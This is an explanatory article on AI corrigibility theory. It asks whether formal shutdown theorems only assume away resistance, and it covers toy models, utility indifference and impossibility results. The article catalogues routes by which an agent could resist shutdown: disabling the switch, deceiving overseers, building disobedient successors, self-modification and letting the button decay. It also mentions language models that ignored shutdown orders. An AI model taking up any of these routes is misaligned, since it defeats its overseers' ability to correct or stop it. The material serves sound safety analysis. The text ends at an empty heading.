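# Are formal corrigibility results empty? The objection that their assumptions exclude resistance

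## Shutdown, corrigibility and the ways an agent can resist

In research on AI safety, an artificial agent is *corrigible* if it accepts, and does not undermine, its developers' attempts to correct it, modify it or shut it down. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that in ordinary English a corrigible person is one who is open to correction. The technical sense goes back to *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent with no incentive to resist correction. Researchers have since proved several theorems showing that an agent of a particular design will not resist shutdown, and others that predict resistance. Critics object that the reassuring theorems assume away every means or motive of resisting, and so show little more than that a non-resisting agent does not resist.

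### Why an agent may gain from avoiding shutdown

Much of the theory concerns agents that maximise expected utility. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a numerical score. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's score by its probability under that action and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. The scores can depend on anything, such as money, cured patients or tidy rooms, and need not depend on the agent's survival.

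Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives a small example. An agent cares only about the number of paperclips it makes, and it recognises that humans want to shut it down. It can allow this or resist. Resisting uses up effort worth one paperclip, but it makes shutdown likely to come after two steps of work instead of one. (A possible life of the agent, written as its sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, is a *trajectory*; the trajectories here are one or two steps long.)

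| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

The agent resists, although resisting loses it one paperclip whenever shutdown comes. Resisting raises the chance of a second step from 10% to 90%, and a second step is worth two paperclips, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 paperclips, which is more than the one it loses. The arithmetic is the same if the agent values vaccine doses or dollars instead of paperclips. This is why people say that an agent may gain from avoiding shutdown "whatever its goal". It needs only a goal that it can serve better by running longer, not a fear of death.

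Soares and colleagues, following the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, hold that the point applies to almost any utility function, and they extend it to corrections short of shutdown. Suppose an agent maximises a function U and learns that its programmers meant it to maximise a different function, U*. It will judge the proposed repair by U, and a future spent pursuing U* usually looks bad by that measure. Knowing what the programmers intended does not change the agent's judgement, because U gives their intentions no weight.

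The "almost any" claim is open to challenge. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that self-preservation can serve one of them without serving the whole set. If the agent also gives weight to what people want, defying a shutdown order has a downside that the paperclip table leaves out. In Thornley's example, a downside worth more than 0.6 of a paperclip would reverse the agent's choice. So the argument needs assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how much weight each has, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have not done enough to support those assumptions.

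He seems to be right as a matter of logic, but it is less clear how reassuring this is, since an agent with a humane-sounding goal may still not give its overseers' wishes enough weight. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction and discovers that drugs achieve this. Its appalled programmers try to shut it down, and the agent has a strong incentive to stop them because shutdown would end the drugging. An agent whose utility function ignores or misreads its overseers' wishes therefore does have the default incentive to resist, but that incentive can vanish if the agent weighs those wishes properly. People disagree about how hard it is to build an agent that does.

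### What corrigibility demands

Soares and colleagues set out four minimum demands on a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it modifies itself and creates new subsystems. Any new agents that it creates must be corrigible too.

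"Corrigibility" aims for good behaviour that comes from the agent's incentives, not from a lack of opportunity to misbehave. It raises the concern that if programmers took the obvious shortcut of adding a penalty for deception without changing the goal, the agent would search for exotic ways of influencing their beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. The paper considers it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a sufficiently clever agent may get around barriers that looked solid to the people who built them.

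An agent has the narrower property of *shutdownability* if it shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent its shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently. Without the competence requirement, a machine that never does anything would pass. The ban on *causing* a press is meant to address the risk that an agent that stands to gain from shutdown might deliberately do harm to provoke it. Thorstad drops that ban because an agent whose actions are leading to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. He adds that the right shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances.

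An agent can be shutdownable and still fall far short of corrigibility. For example, an agent might stop as soon as anyone presses the button, but never report that the button's wiring has corroded, and undo every edit to its goals once it is running again. This agent is shutdownable, but it fails at least two of the four demands.

A forum post, *Simplifying Corrigibility*, argues for reducing the concept to a bare minimum and solving that first. When a commenter asked where this left manipulation, the reply was that manipulating the programmers falls under a separate heading, safe exploration, because its effects would be drastic and permanent. There is a decent case for the minimal approach. Once a system has really stopped, its programmers can change whatever they like in it, so shutdown makes every other correction possible. But that holds only if the whole system has stopped, including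 anything it built, and only if the overseers knew enough to give the order. The broader demands of corrigibility cover those conditions, so a proof of shutdownability is worth having but does not prove corrigibility.

### Routes of resistance

*Resistance* here means anything an agent does, or deliberately leaves undone, that makes a wanted shutdown or correction less likely to succeed. The shutdown or correction must be wanted because an agent can also make the programmers less likely to press the button by reassuring them, for example by taking extra care to make a new subsystem obedient. Soares and colleagues rightly decline to call that manipulation. The ways to resist fall into six groups.

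- *Disabling or overriding the switch.* The agent deletes the shutdown code, guards the button, or just carries on working after the order arrives, which is what most of the disobedient responses amounted to when Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, sent seven language models shutdown orders that the models had no way to verify.
- *Misleading or persuading the overseer.* The agent leaves the switch alone and works on the person who would use it. Silence can be enough: *Human Control* (2023) faults an earlier design for giving the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.
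- *Building successors or copies.* The original stops while its work continues elsewhere. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. If that software ignores the button, stopping the agent does not stop the machines.
- *Changing itself.* The agent rewrites its own code or goals, and the later version no longer responds to the switch as the earlier one did.
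- *Letting the switch decay.* The button breaks, or a software update cuts it off, and the agent spends nothing on repairs and tells nobody.
- *Blocking shutdown as a by-product of other work.* Thornley's paperclip maker builds a factory on the most convenient site, which happens to be on top of the only button that shuts it down.

Unlike the other ways shutdown can fail, decay and by-products require no motive to resist, which limits what any theorem about incentives can show. A proof that an agent gains nothing by preventing shutdown rules out spending resources on sabotage, but it does not show that the agent will spend resources on maintaining the shutdown mechanism. If the agent really is indifferent, it will not. Thornley considers the factory a minor problem, because the agent would have left the button alone if the button had been anywhere else, and developers could install several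 means of shutdown so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. That answer is reasonable for a single building, but it gets weaker as the agent's projects spread, since a large enough project can block many switches at once.

### What a formal result consists of

A formal result about shutdown starts from a *model*, which lists the situations that can arise, the actions the agent can take in them and what it can observe. It then adds assumptions about the agent, chiefly how it chooses, and about the environment, such as what each action leads to and how the overseers behave. The conclusion is about the agent's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation.

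The first theorem in *Corrigibility* is small enough to take apart. Its model has three steps. The agent acts; the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent sees which; the agent acts again, and some of its final actions count as shutting down. The agent maximises expected utility with a function made of two pieces. If nobody presses the button, it gets its ordinary task score. If somebody does, it gets a fixed reward *c* for shutting down and less for anything else. The environment offers the agent a manipulative opening action, which lowers its task score by an amount χ compared with a default action but also lowers the probability of a press by an amount δ. The conclusion is that the agent will choose manipulation whenever *c* is below the threshold

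ζ = *v* − *p*χ/δ,

where *v* is the task score of the manipulative action if no press follows, and *p* is the probability of no press under the default action.

Putting the paperclip numbers into this formula (*v* = 2, *p* = 0.1, χ = 1 and δ = 0.8) gives a threshold of 1.875. An agent that would receive less than 1.875 paperclips' worth of utility for obeying the button will give something up to keep people from pressing it. A companion theorem covers the opposite mistake, in which *c* is too high and the agent will give something up to get the button pressed.

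If we remove the manipulative action from the model but keep the agent's utility function and the badly chosen *c*, the conclusion no longer follows, because the agent has no way to act on its incentive. The existence of that action is the theorem's *decisive premise*, the assumption without which its conclusion about resistance does not follow. In other theorems, the decisive premise concerns the agent's preferences or the overseer.

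A model *contains* a route of resistance if the agent in it can take that route and doing so affects whether shutdown succeeds. If the model lacks the route, the theorem doesn't show what the agent would do if it had the option. Some models include a route as an explicit action. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the agent has an action BLOCK, which prevents its own shutdown, and an action CAUSE, which brings it about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an action REWIRE, a crude form of self-modification that replaces all the agent's later rewards with a large constant.

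A missing route to resistance can be harder to spot. The three-step model in *Corrigibility* at first scores obedience by the agent's final action alone, so an agent that first built a disobedient successor and then switched itself off would count as fully obedient. Soares and colleagues recognise this, and in the next part of the paper they make the shutdown score depend on the first action as well. Only with this change can they ask whether the agent will keep its creations obedient. The design they were examining would not, because the agent would not accept even the slightest loss on its task to make the construction machinery respond to the shutdown button.

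Even when a model gives the agent a way to resist shutdown, the result may define resistance too narrowly to count it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) has the advantage of studying policies that could avoid shutdown but do not, which it contrasts with earlier setups that force the agent to choose the desired action. But under its definition, an agent can delay shutdown for a time, and even improperly influence the decision, and still count as not resisting if it shuts down later.

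A corrigibility result can depend as much on its assumptions about the environment as on the list of actions available to the agent. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) claims that its proposed agent meets six requirements, including some on subagents and successors, under stated conditions. One condition is that the designers take certain physical measures when they build the agent. Another is that nothing in the universe actively works against a successful shutdown, so the result does not cover an outsider who is trying to keep the agent running.

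## The charge of emptiness and the standard replies

An agent with an effective way to prevent its shutdown, and enough reason to use it, would use it. Any theorem that predicts no resistance must therefore assume that the agent lacks either the means or a sufficient motive. Critics suspect that the theorems do nothing more than assume this. They have mostly made this objection to particular papers, and the general version below is a reconstruction.

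1. A theorem about corrigibility shows only how an agent behaves in a model, under stated assumptions.
2. Deliberate resistance takes a means and a motive.
3. Every theorem that predicts no resistance assumes away the means or the motive.
4. To assume away the means or the motive is to assume that the agent does not resist.
5. A theorem that assumes its own conclusion gives no information about real agents.
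6. So theorems that predict no resistance give no information about real agents.

Premises 1 and 2 are harmless, and premise 3 is close to a truth of logic, so the argument depends on premises 4 and 5. Both are ambiguous, and on one reading they would imply that all of mathematics is empty, along with the theory of corrigibility.

### Why containment cannot be the complaint

In any valid proof, the premises already contain the conclusion. Philosophers have long found this puzzling, because it seems to imply that nobody can learn anything from a proof. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace the puzzle to a standard way of measuring information. On this measure, a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it rules out, so a sentence with probability Pr has content 1 − Pr. A logical truth holds in every possible situation, so it has probability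 1 and content 0. When an argument is valid, the sentence "if the premises hold, the conclusion holds" is a logical truth, so by this measure the step from premises to conclusion adds no information.

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction", and asked what point logic and mathematics would have if this were the whole truth about them. Michael Dummett objected that, on this view, anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would thereby know all its theorems, which he called nonsense. Carl Hempel was more willing to accept the view. He held that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates of geometry, though it may be psychologically new to us, since a proof makes us realise what we committed ourselves to in accepting the postulates. Even on Hempel's view, a proof is useful to an engineer, who may be willing to build an agent with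 certain properties without knowing what follows from them.

Hintikka tried to measure what deduction yields. He separated *depth information*, which deduction never increases and which no general procedure can compute, from *surface information*, which is computable and grows when a proof brings new individuals into the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) points out, as a serious limit, that only a fragment of first-order deductions and no propositional ones score above zero. D'Agostino and Floridi propose that even a propositional inference can be informative, when every proof of it must temporarily use information that the premises do not contain. In reasoning by cases, for example, we suppose first that somebody presses the button, then that nobody does, and see what holds either way.

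Whichever account is right, short lists of assumptions sometimes have consequences that nobody expected. Thornley draws this lesson from decision theory, where a few simple conditions on preference imply that an agent maximises expected utility. "Small hats", as he puts it, "can hold large rabbits". He proposes to use the same method for engineering, searching for simple conditions that imply shutdownability.

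None of this answers the charge against the corrigibility theorems, though, because surprise and length of proof are poor guides to whether a result is empty. An author could hide the assumption "this agent never resists" in ten definitions and derive it as a theorem forty pages later. The worry behind premise 4 is closer to the fallacy of begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this fallacy can occur in several ways, and the relevant one here is that a person who doubted the conclusion would have no independent reason to grant the premise. So the charge has to be about which premises the conclusion depends on and what grounds anyone could have for accepting them.

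### Four complaints under one name

People who call a corrigibility result empty may mean any of four things, and a reply that answers one often doesn't answer another.

One form of the charge is that the model leaves out the action by which the agent would resist. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes a similar complaint about Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*. In Arbital's rough summary, their method has a learning algorithm update itself after each interruption as though it had received exactly the reward it expected, so that it does not learn to avoid interruptions. Arbital objects that this changes only what happens *after* an interruption, and does not cover an AI that foresees being switched off and acts before anyone has ever interrupted it. Strictly, then, the method leaves out a kind of foresight and the actions that would come from it. Arbital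 still calls the paper groundbreaking, and complains about press coverage that mistook it for a general solution.

In a model with a stipulated aversion, the agent can resist, but the model's author gives it a dislike of resisting strong enough to outweigh everything else. A critic will say that nobody knows how to build this dislike. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to govern AI agents, quotes a requirement from the technical literature that the utility gap that makes evading shutdown impermissible "should be infinitely larger" than the utilities at stake in the task. An infinite gap settles the result by assumption, because nothing at stake in the task could outweigh it.

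One form of the charge is redefinition, in which an author proves something weaker than corrigibility and calls it corrigibility. Many authors avoid this by being open about the difference. *Human Control* defines what it calls a variant of corrigibility and names it "shutdown instructability". *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* opens by warning that it does not yet address the whole corrigibility problem, or even the whole shutdown problem. It asks for an agent that responds to the button, does not want to manipulate it, and wants the same to be true of any agents it creates and of every later generation. The charge is fair when the label covers more than the proof does, which is roughly the criticism one early reader made of *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*.

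The demand for competence can be weakened in the same way. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) score their agents on a measure called Usefulness. As Thorstad explains, it compares an agent only with the best that any agent could do in a life of the same length. An agent that passes up an easy chance to run for longer and achieve more can therefore still get a perfect score. Thorstad adds that Cullen and colleagues know that the measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

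*The unverifiable premise.* The critic grants that the theorem is informative but denies that anyone could know that a real system meets its premises. A premise about an agent's preferences over all possible trajectories is hard to check in a trained neural network, because its developers never wrote those preferences down. This complaint doesn't need premise 4, and its conclusion is nearly as damaging, since it implies that no one could rely on the theorem for real agents.

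### One toy theorem in three versions

A small example shows how these complaints differ. An agent makes one choice, and afterwards its overseers may press a shutdown button. The agent stops if the press gets through and keeps working otherwise. All three versions of the theorem conclude that the agent does not block the button.

In the *no way to block* version, the agent can choose only between two ways of doing its job, and neither affects the button. The theorem is that the agent stops whenever the overseers press the button, whatever its utility function. It holds for Thornley's paperclip maker, and even for an agent that ranks shutdown below every other outcome. The missing-action complaint is clearly correct here, because the proof rests on the agent having no action that could prevent shutdown.

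The *blocking ranked last* version gives the agent a real choice. It can LEAVE the button alone, in which case the chance of shutdown is 90%, or BLOCK it, which cuts the chance to 10%. But the author stipulates that the agent ranks every outcome in which it blocked below every outcome in which it did not. That stipulation is enough to prove that the agent chooses LEAVE. The proof uses neither the percentages nor the value of the work, so changing them would not affect it.

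In the *indifferent to shutdown* version, the environment stays the same but the stipulated ranking goes. The agent now gives the same utility, *v*, to being stopped and to carrying on. Blocking takes a little effort, which costs the agent a small amount *c* however things turn out. Its expected utilities are:

LEAVE: 0.9*v* + 0.1*v* = *v*

BLOCK: 0.1(*v* − *c*) + 0.9(*v* − *c*) = *v* − *c*

So the agent leaves the button alone whenever *c* is greater than zero. Now put an ordinary expected-utility maximiser in the same position. Suppose that it values carrying on at 10 and being stopped at 0, and that the cost of blocking is 0.01:

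LEAVE: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

BLOCK: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 = 8.99

The ordinary maximiser blocks shutdown. This answers the complaint that the model has no action for resisting, since it contains such an action and an agent that prefers to stay on will use it.

A critic might still say that the cost *c* is really a stipulated aversion to blocking. But the ordinary maximiser faces the same cost and blocks anyway, so the cost cannot explain the result by itself. Indifference cannot explain it by itself either. If blocking saved effort, as when Thornley's paperclip maker builds its factory over the button, *c* would be negative and the indifferent agent would block. If *c* were zero, the two actions would tie and the theorem would give no answer. An agent can also care a great deal about staying on and still leave the button alone, if *c* is high enough. An agent can therefore be indifferent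 to shutdown and still resist it, or not be indifferent and still not resist. In this case premise 4 of the charge is false.

The other two complaints still apply. Because this agent is indifferent, it will not spend resources to block the button, but it also will not spend them to repair a broken button or report the breakage. It therefore fails one of the four demands that Soares and colleagues make, and anyone who called it corrigible could be accused of redefining the term.

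The premise must also hold almost exactly. Suppose the agent values carrying on more than being stopped, by a small gap *g*. By blocking, it now gains 0.8*g* and loses 0.01, so it blocks once *g* exceeds 0.0125, which is one eight-hundredth of the ordinary maximiser's gap of 10. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm so fine a balance in a trained system.

| Version | Would an ordinary maximiser block? | Main complaint |
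|---|---|---|
| No way to block | No, it cannot | Missing action |
| Blocking ranked last | Yes | Stipulated aversion |
| Indifferent to shutdown | Yes | Unverifiable premise, and redefinition if the author calls the agent corrigible |

### Reply: the design does better than another agent

The most common defence is that a theorem can be informative without showing that an agent is safe, because it can show that one design does better than another under the same assumptions. A theorem has *comparative force* when the proposed agent does not resist and a *comparison agent*, usually an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, does resist in the same environment. As in a controlled experiment, both agents in the toy model face the same button, odds and penalty for blocking, so the environment alone cannot explain why blocking gains the ordinary maximiser 7.99 but loses the indifferent agent 0.01.

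*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offers a more general comparison because it proves an impossibility result alongside its positive ones. The impossibility result concerns agents that maximise a single stream of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Shutting down brings zero reward for ever, while rewiring brings a constant reward more than twice the best that the agent could otherwise get in a step. If the best ordinary reward is 1 and each step counts for nine-tenths of the one before, an endless run of the best ordinary rewards is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while an endless run after rewiring is worth more than 20. The paper takes five corrigibility criteria from Soares and colleagues and concludes that no single reward function can make such an agent meet all of them in every environment that offers these options. If another design does meet them all in these environments,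 the design must be at least part of the reason.

Comparative force is a good answer to the missing-action complaint, because a comparison agent can resist only if the model includes that option. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about stipulated aversion. The *blocking ranked last* version in the table also has comparative force, because the ordinary maximiser blocks and the agent that ranks blocking last does not. An author can always get a favourable comparison by writing the desired behaviour into one of the two agents.

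The choice of comparison agent matters as well. If the ordinary maximiser also lost 8 units of utility from defying its overseers, blocking would be worth only 0.99 to it, and it would leave the button alone. The indifferent design would then have no advantage over it. Thorstad thinks agents with some respect for human wishes are a realistic prospect, and anyone who agrees will give little weight to an advantage over an agent with none. Even at its best, this reply cannot show that a design is safe in absolute terms, since a design can be safer than a bad alternative and still be too dangerous to use.

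### Reply: the theorem locates what engineers must secure

A theorem can also be worth having because it identifies the condition on which safety depends. Let *p* be the chance of shutdown if the agent leaves the button alone, and *q* the chance if it blocks. The agent leaves the button alone when

(*p* − *q*)*g* < *c*.

This is more useful to developers than the instruction to build an agent that doesn't resist. They can train the agent to care less about staying on, which reduces *g*. They can also guard the button better, which raises *c*, or install several buttons so that blocking one achieves little, which brings *q* closer to *p*.

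*The Law of Stop* takes the same approach to technical results, identifying the conditions that someone still has to meet. In Thornley's work, it finds the condition that "the actual costs of manipulating the button are always greater still", which has the same form as the inequality above. It also describes Vincent Conitzer's proposal for a system whose main goal is to be shut down. While the system is too weak to reach that goal, it does useful work as a secondary objective. Once it is capable enough to defeat its containment, it shuts itself down. Developers would presumably have to ensure that the system has no quicker and more harmful way to get itself shut down.

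The problem with this reply is that even empty theorems identify some condition. Under the *no way to block* version, engineers have to keep the agent away from anything that could affect its shutdown. That is a meaningful instruction, but it is ordinary containment, and it gets harder to follow as developers give agents web access, tools and robot bodies. Under the *blocking ranked last* version, they have to build an agent that ranks blocking last, which is the problem they started with. So the reply succeeds only where meeting the condition is a different task from preventing resistance and somebody has some idea how to do it. Accepting the reply also means accepting that the theorem alone makes nobody safer, since all the assurance has to come from the engineering.

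### Reply: the premise is easier to instil than non-resistance

This reply challenges premise 4 most directly. Its defenders accept that the premises imply non-resistance, and add that developers could train an agent to satisfy the premises more easily than they could train it not to resist. If that is true, the proof is useful in practice, because developers who can't produce non-resistance directly can gain assurance of it by training an agent to satisfy the premises.

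The clearest example is Thornley's proposal to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. He proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property suited to keeping agents from resisting shutdown. The definition of POST contains no reference to buttons, overseers or blocking. Cullen and colleagues train for it with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, which gives the agent an incentive to vary the length at random. Trainers can count how often an agent picks each length, but to train directly against resistance, they would have to recognise it in all its forms. An agent that resisted without their noticing would still receive its reward.

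Thorstad doubts that the detour is necessary. Thornley has argued that it would be hard to train agents by hand to dislike manipulating shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that this training is unnecessary unless agents would otherwise tend to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He is right that the need for the detour depends on what ordinary training produces, but a developer who isn't sure of that still has a reason to want a second safeguard if it is easy to add.

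POST may require an agent to forgo rewards. Thorstad describes a small grid world in which an agent collects coins and the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An agent trained to satisfy POST picks each length at random, however many coins it could collect in the longer game. The evidence is also narrower than the premise. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible scores in grid worlds, but POST covers all of an agent's preferences, and an agent might choose at random between two steps and five while strongly preferring ten years of operation to one. This reply therefore means that the proof cannot stand on its own, because "easier to instil" is an empirical claim that only training and testing can support.

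### Reply: theorems that predict resistance idealise too

Defenders can also reply that theorems predicting that agents *will* resist shutdown rest on strong assumptions too. Thorstad examines one of Thornley's, which implies that an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. One of the theorem's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. This is almost the opposite of *blocking ranked last*, which stipulates an overwhelming aversion to tampering. Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. On his reading, their prediction of resistance depends on the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that does well in training, which he finds implausible for current systems.

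Anyone who dismisses the reassuring theorems merely because they idealise should dismiss the alarming ones too. A fair reply is that the two kinds of theorem serve different purposes. A warning can be useful if it shows that resistance *could* arise from innocent-looking assumptions, since that is reason enough to check, whereas a safety case needs its premises to hold in the actual system. But people who use the alarming theorems to argue that resistance is *likely* need the same support for their premises, and Thorstad is right to ask for it.

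This is the weakest of the four replies as a defence of corrigibility results, because it could be true even if neither kind of theorem is informative about real systems. But it helps show where the two sides disagree. If an agent's attitude to tampering with its own off switch decides whether it accepts or resists shutdown, then researchers need to find out which attitudes training produces, which neither kind of theorem can establish.

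## Indifference to the shutdown button

The indifferent agent in the toy theorem assigned the same utility to being stopped and to carrying on, but the theorem gave no method for building such an agent. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method called *utility indifference*. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Armstrong and their colleagues wrote a variant of it as a formula, proved that it removes one kind of incentive to resist, and found serious faults in it.

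The method is meant to improve on giving the agent a fixed reward for obeying the button. Such a reward has to be neither too low nor too high, and it has to change with the agent's prospects, because even a perfectly chosen reward can become wrong later. If the agent wins the lottery, for example, it can achieve far more by carrying on, and the reward that used to make it indifferent is now too low.

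### The correction term

The designers start with two utility functions. Uₙ scores normal operation and Uₛ scores shutting down properly. In the three-step model, *a*₁ is the agent's first action, *o* its observation of the button and *a*₂ its final action. The agent's combined utility function U is:

U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = Uₙ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if nobody presses the button

U(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = Uₛ(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody does

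The correction term *f* is:

*f*(*a*₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; *a*₁] − E[Uₛ | press; *a*₁]

Here E[Uₙ | no press; *a*₁] is the normal score the agent expects after taking *a*₁, counting only the cases in which nobody presses the button. This part of *f* compensates the agent for what it loses by being stopped. The other part subtracts the score the agent expects from shutting down, so the agent has no reason to seek a press either.

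If nobody presses the button, the agent's expected utility is E[Uₙ | no press; *a*₁]. If somebody does, it is the agent's average shutdown score, plus E[Uₙ | no press; *a*₁], minus the same average shutdown score. The shutdown scores cancel, so the chance of a press doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, and the agent will not give up any normal utility to change that chance.

Soares and colleagues also conclude that after a press, the agent does whatever Uₛ recommends, because *a*₁ has already fixed the value of *f* and the final action can't change it. Before a press, they conclude, the agent acts exactly like an ordinary maximiser of Uₙ that is certain nobody will ever press the button. The agent may know that a press is likely, but this knowledge doesn't affect its choice. Most of the method's faults come from this behaviour before a press.

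### What the correction changes and what it leaves alone

Suppose that working is worth 10 to an agent and shutdown is worth 0. The chance of a press is 0.5, and for a cost of 1 the agent can block the button completely. Without the correction, its expected utilities are:

LEAVE: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

BLOCK: 10 − 1 = 9

So the agent blocks the button. With the correction, leaving the button alone gives *f* = 10 − 0 = 10, and the comparison becomes:

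LEAVE: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10

BLOCK: 10 − 1 = 9

The corrected agent leaves the button alone. Both agents face the same button and the same odds, and would lose the same utility by blocking it, so the difference in their behavior comes from the correction. The formula doesn't stipulate an aversion to blocking, since Uₙ, Uₛ and *f* need not mention it. Armstrong did design the correction to cancel the motive for resistance, as a critic could point out, but designers could calculate it from two utility functions and the agent's own forecasts, without first listing all the ways to resist. That is a different task from building an agent that doesn't resist, although Soares and colleagues warn that writing Uₛ is hard too. For example, if the shutdown order arrives when an agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping its machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while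 taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days.

Now suppose that the button will stop working unless the agent maintains it, at a cost of 1. For the corrected agent:

MAINTAIN: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 9) = 9

LET IT DECAY: 10

The indifferent agent lets the shutdown button decay. An ordinary maximiser would do the same, so the correction gives no advantage against this form of resistance.

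The fault also affects the agent's ability to shut down. Suppose an action gains the agent 0.01 of normal utility but wrecks that ability, lowering Uₛ by 1,000. *f* then rises by 0.01 to match the gain and by another 1,000 to offset the loss, so the agent expects to gain 0.01 even if somebody presses the button. This explains why the agent on the construction project would not spend resources on obedient machinery. Soares and colleagues think this will be difficult to repair, because an agent can't behave exactly like a normal maximiser before the press and also make sacrifices that a normal maximiser would not make.

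### Managing the news

An agent that acts as though nobody will press the button can also have an incentive to press it. In an example from Soares and colleagues, somebody is about to toss a coin, and the agent's normal utility will be 10 if it lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can watch, or it can first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so its average normal score given no press is 10. The correction makes it expect 10 when the arm presses the button as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

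The philosopher David Lewis called this kind of mistake "managing the news", in which an agent arranges to receive good news instead of bringing about good outcomes. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent with no access to its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans went badly, so that people would shut it down. Conversely, if the agent expected its programmers to stop it after an event it rated very highly, it would have an incentive to change the programmers.

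The formula therefore does not remove every incentive to cause or prevent a press, even though the proof about what the agent would give up to change the odds is valid. The proof compares actions by their normal score *given no press*, and building the arm raises that score by changing which cases count. Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might avoid the problem by reasoning counterfactually, considering what would happen if nobody pressed the button instead of only the cases where nobody does.

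These failures are good evidence that the theorem is not empty, because they are consequences of the formula that its designers neither built in nor wanted. If the formula had simply stipulated that the agent never resists, nobody could have used it to discover an agent that builds button-pressing arms.

### Indifference against sensible betting

Some of these problems affect every design of this kind. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a forum post by Audere (2023), shows that two desirable conditions on an agent's preferences cannot both hold in every situation unless the preferences are circular.

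Under the *sane pure bets* condition, if two actions lead to the same probability of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. Under the *weak indifference* condition, the agent should prefer one action to another if the first has higher expected utility both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, even if the two actions lead to different probabilities of shutdown. An agent that broke this second condition would in effect be giving up expected utility to change its chance of being shut down.

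The proof replaces shutdown with a war between Northland and Southland, one of which must win. We want the agent to be indifferent to which country wins. The agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier usually persuades the king he visits to surrender, and he charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. In the table, the first letter of each action is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

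| Action | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers NS, which has the higher expected payoff. SS yields 0.1 more than NS whoever wins, so by weak indifference the agent prefers SS to NS. It prefers SN to SS, again by sane pure bets. But NN yields 0.1 more than SN whoever wins, so the agent also prefers NN to SN, and its preferences form a cycle. Audere adds that the same kind of problem can be constructed for any utility function that doesn't give every outcome the same score.

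The agent designed by Soares and colleagues satisfies weak indifference but does not bet sensibly. Suppose it can make a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The bet has no effect on the chance of a press. If that chance is 50%, the bet loses about half a million paperclips on average, but the agent takes it because its choices depend only on what happens if nobody presses the button.

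It is less clear how much we should regret the conflict. One commenter on the post described an AI that is supposed to improve human intelligence with nanomedicine. It could carry out careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence quickly and makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance of a button press is close to zero either way, the sane pure bets condition favours the virus. This is a fair objection to the condition as a universal rule, since two actions can make shutdown equally unlikely for very different reasons. But it doesn't make an agent that accepts million-to-one bets against its own shutdown any more attractive. Audere advises looking for designs that break one of the conditions in clear and limited ways, and this is more useful than continuing to search for one that satisfies both.

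### Holtman's safety layer

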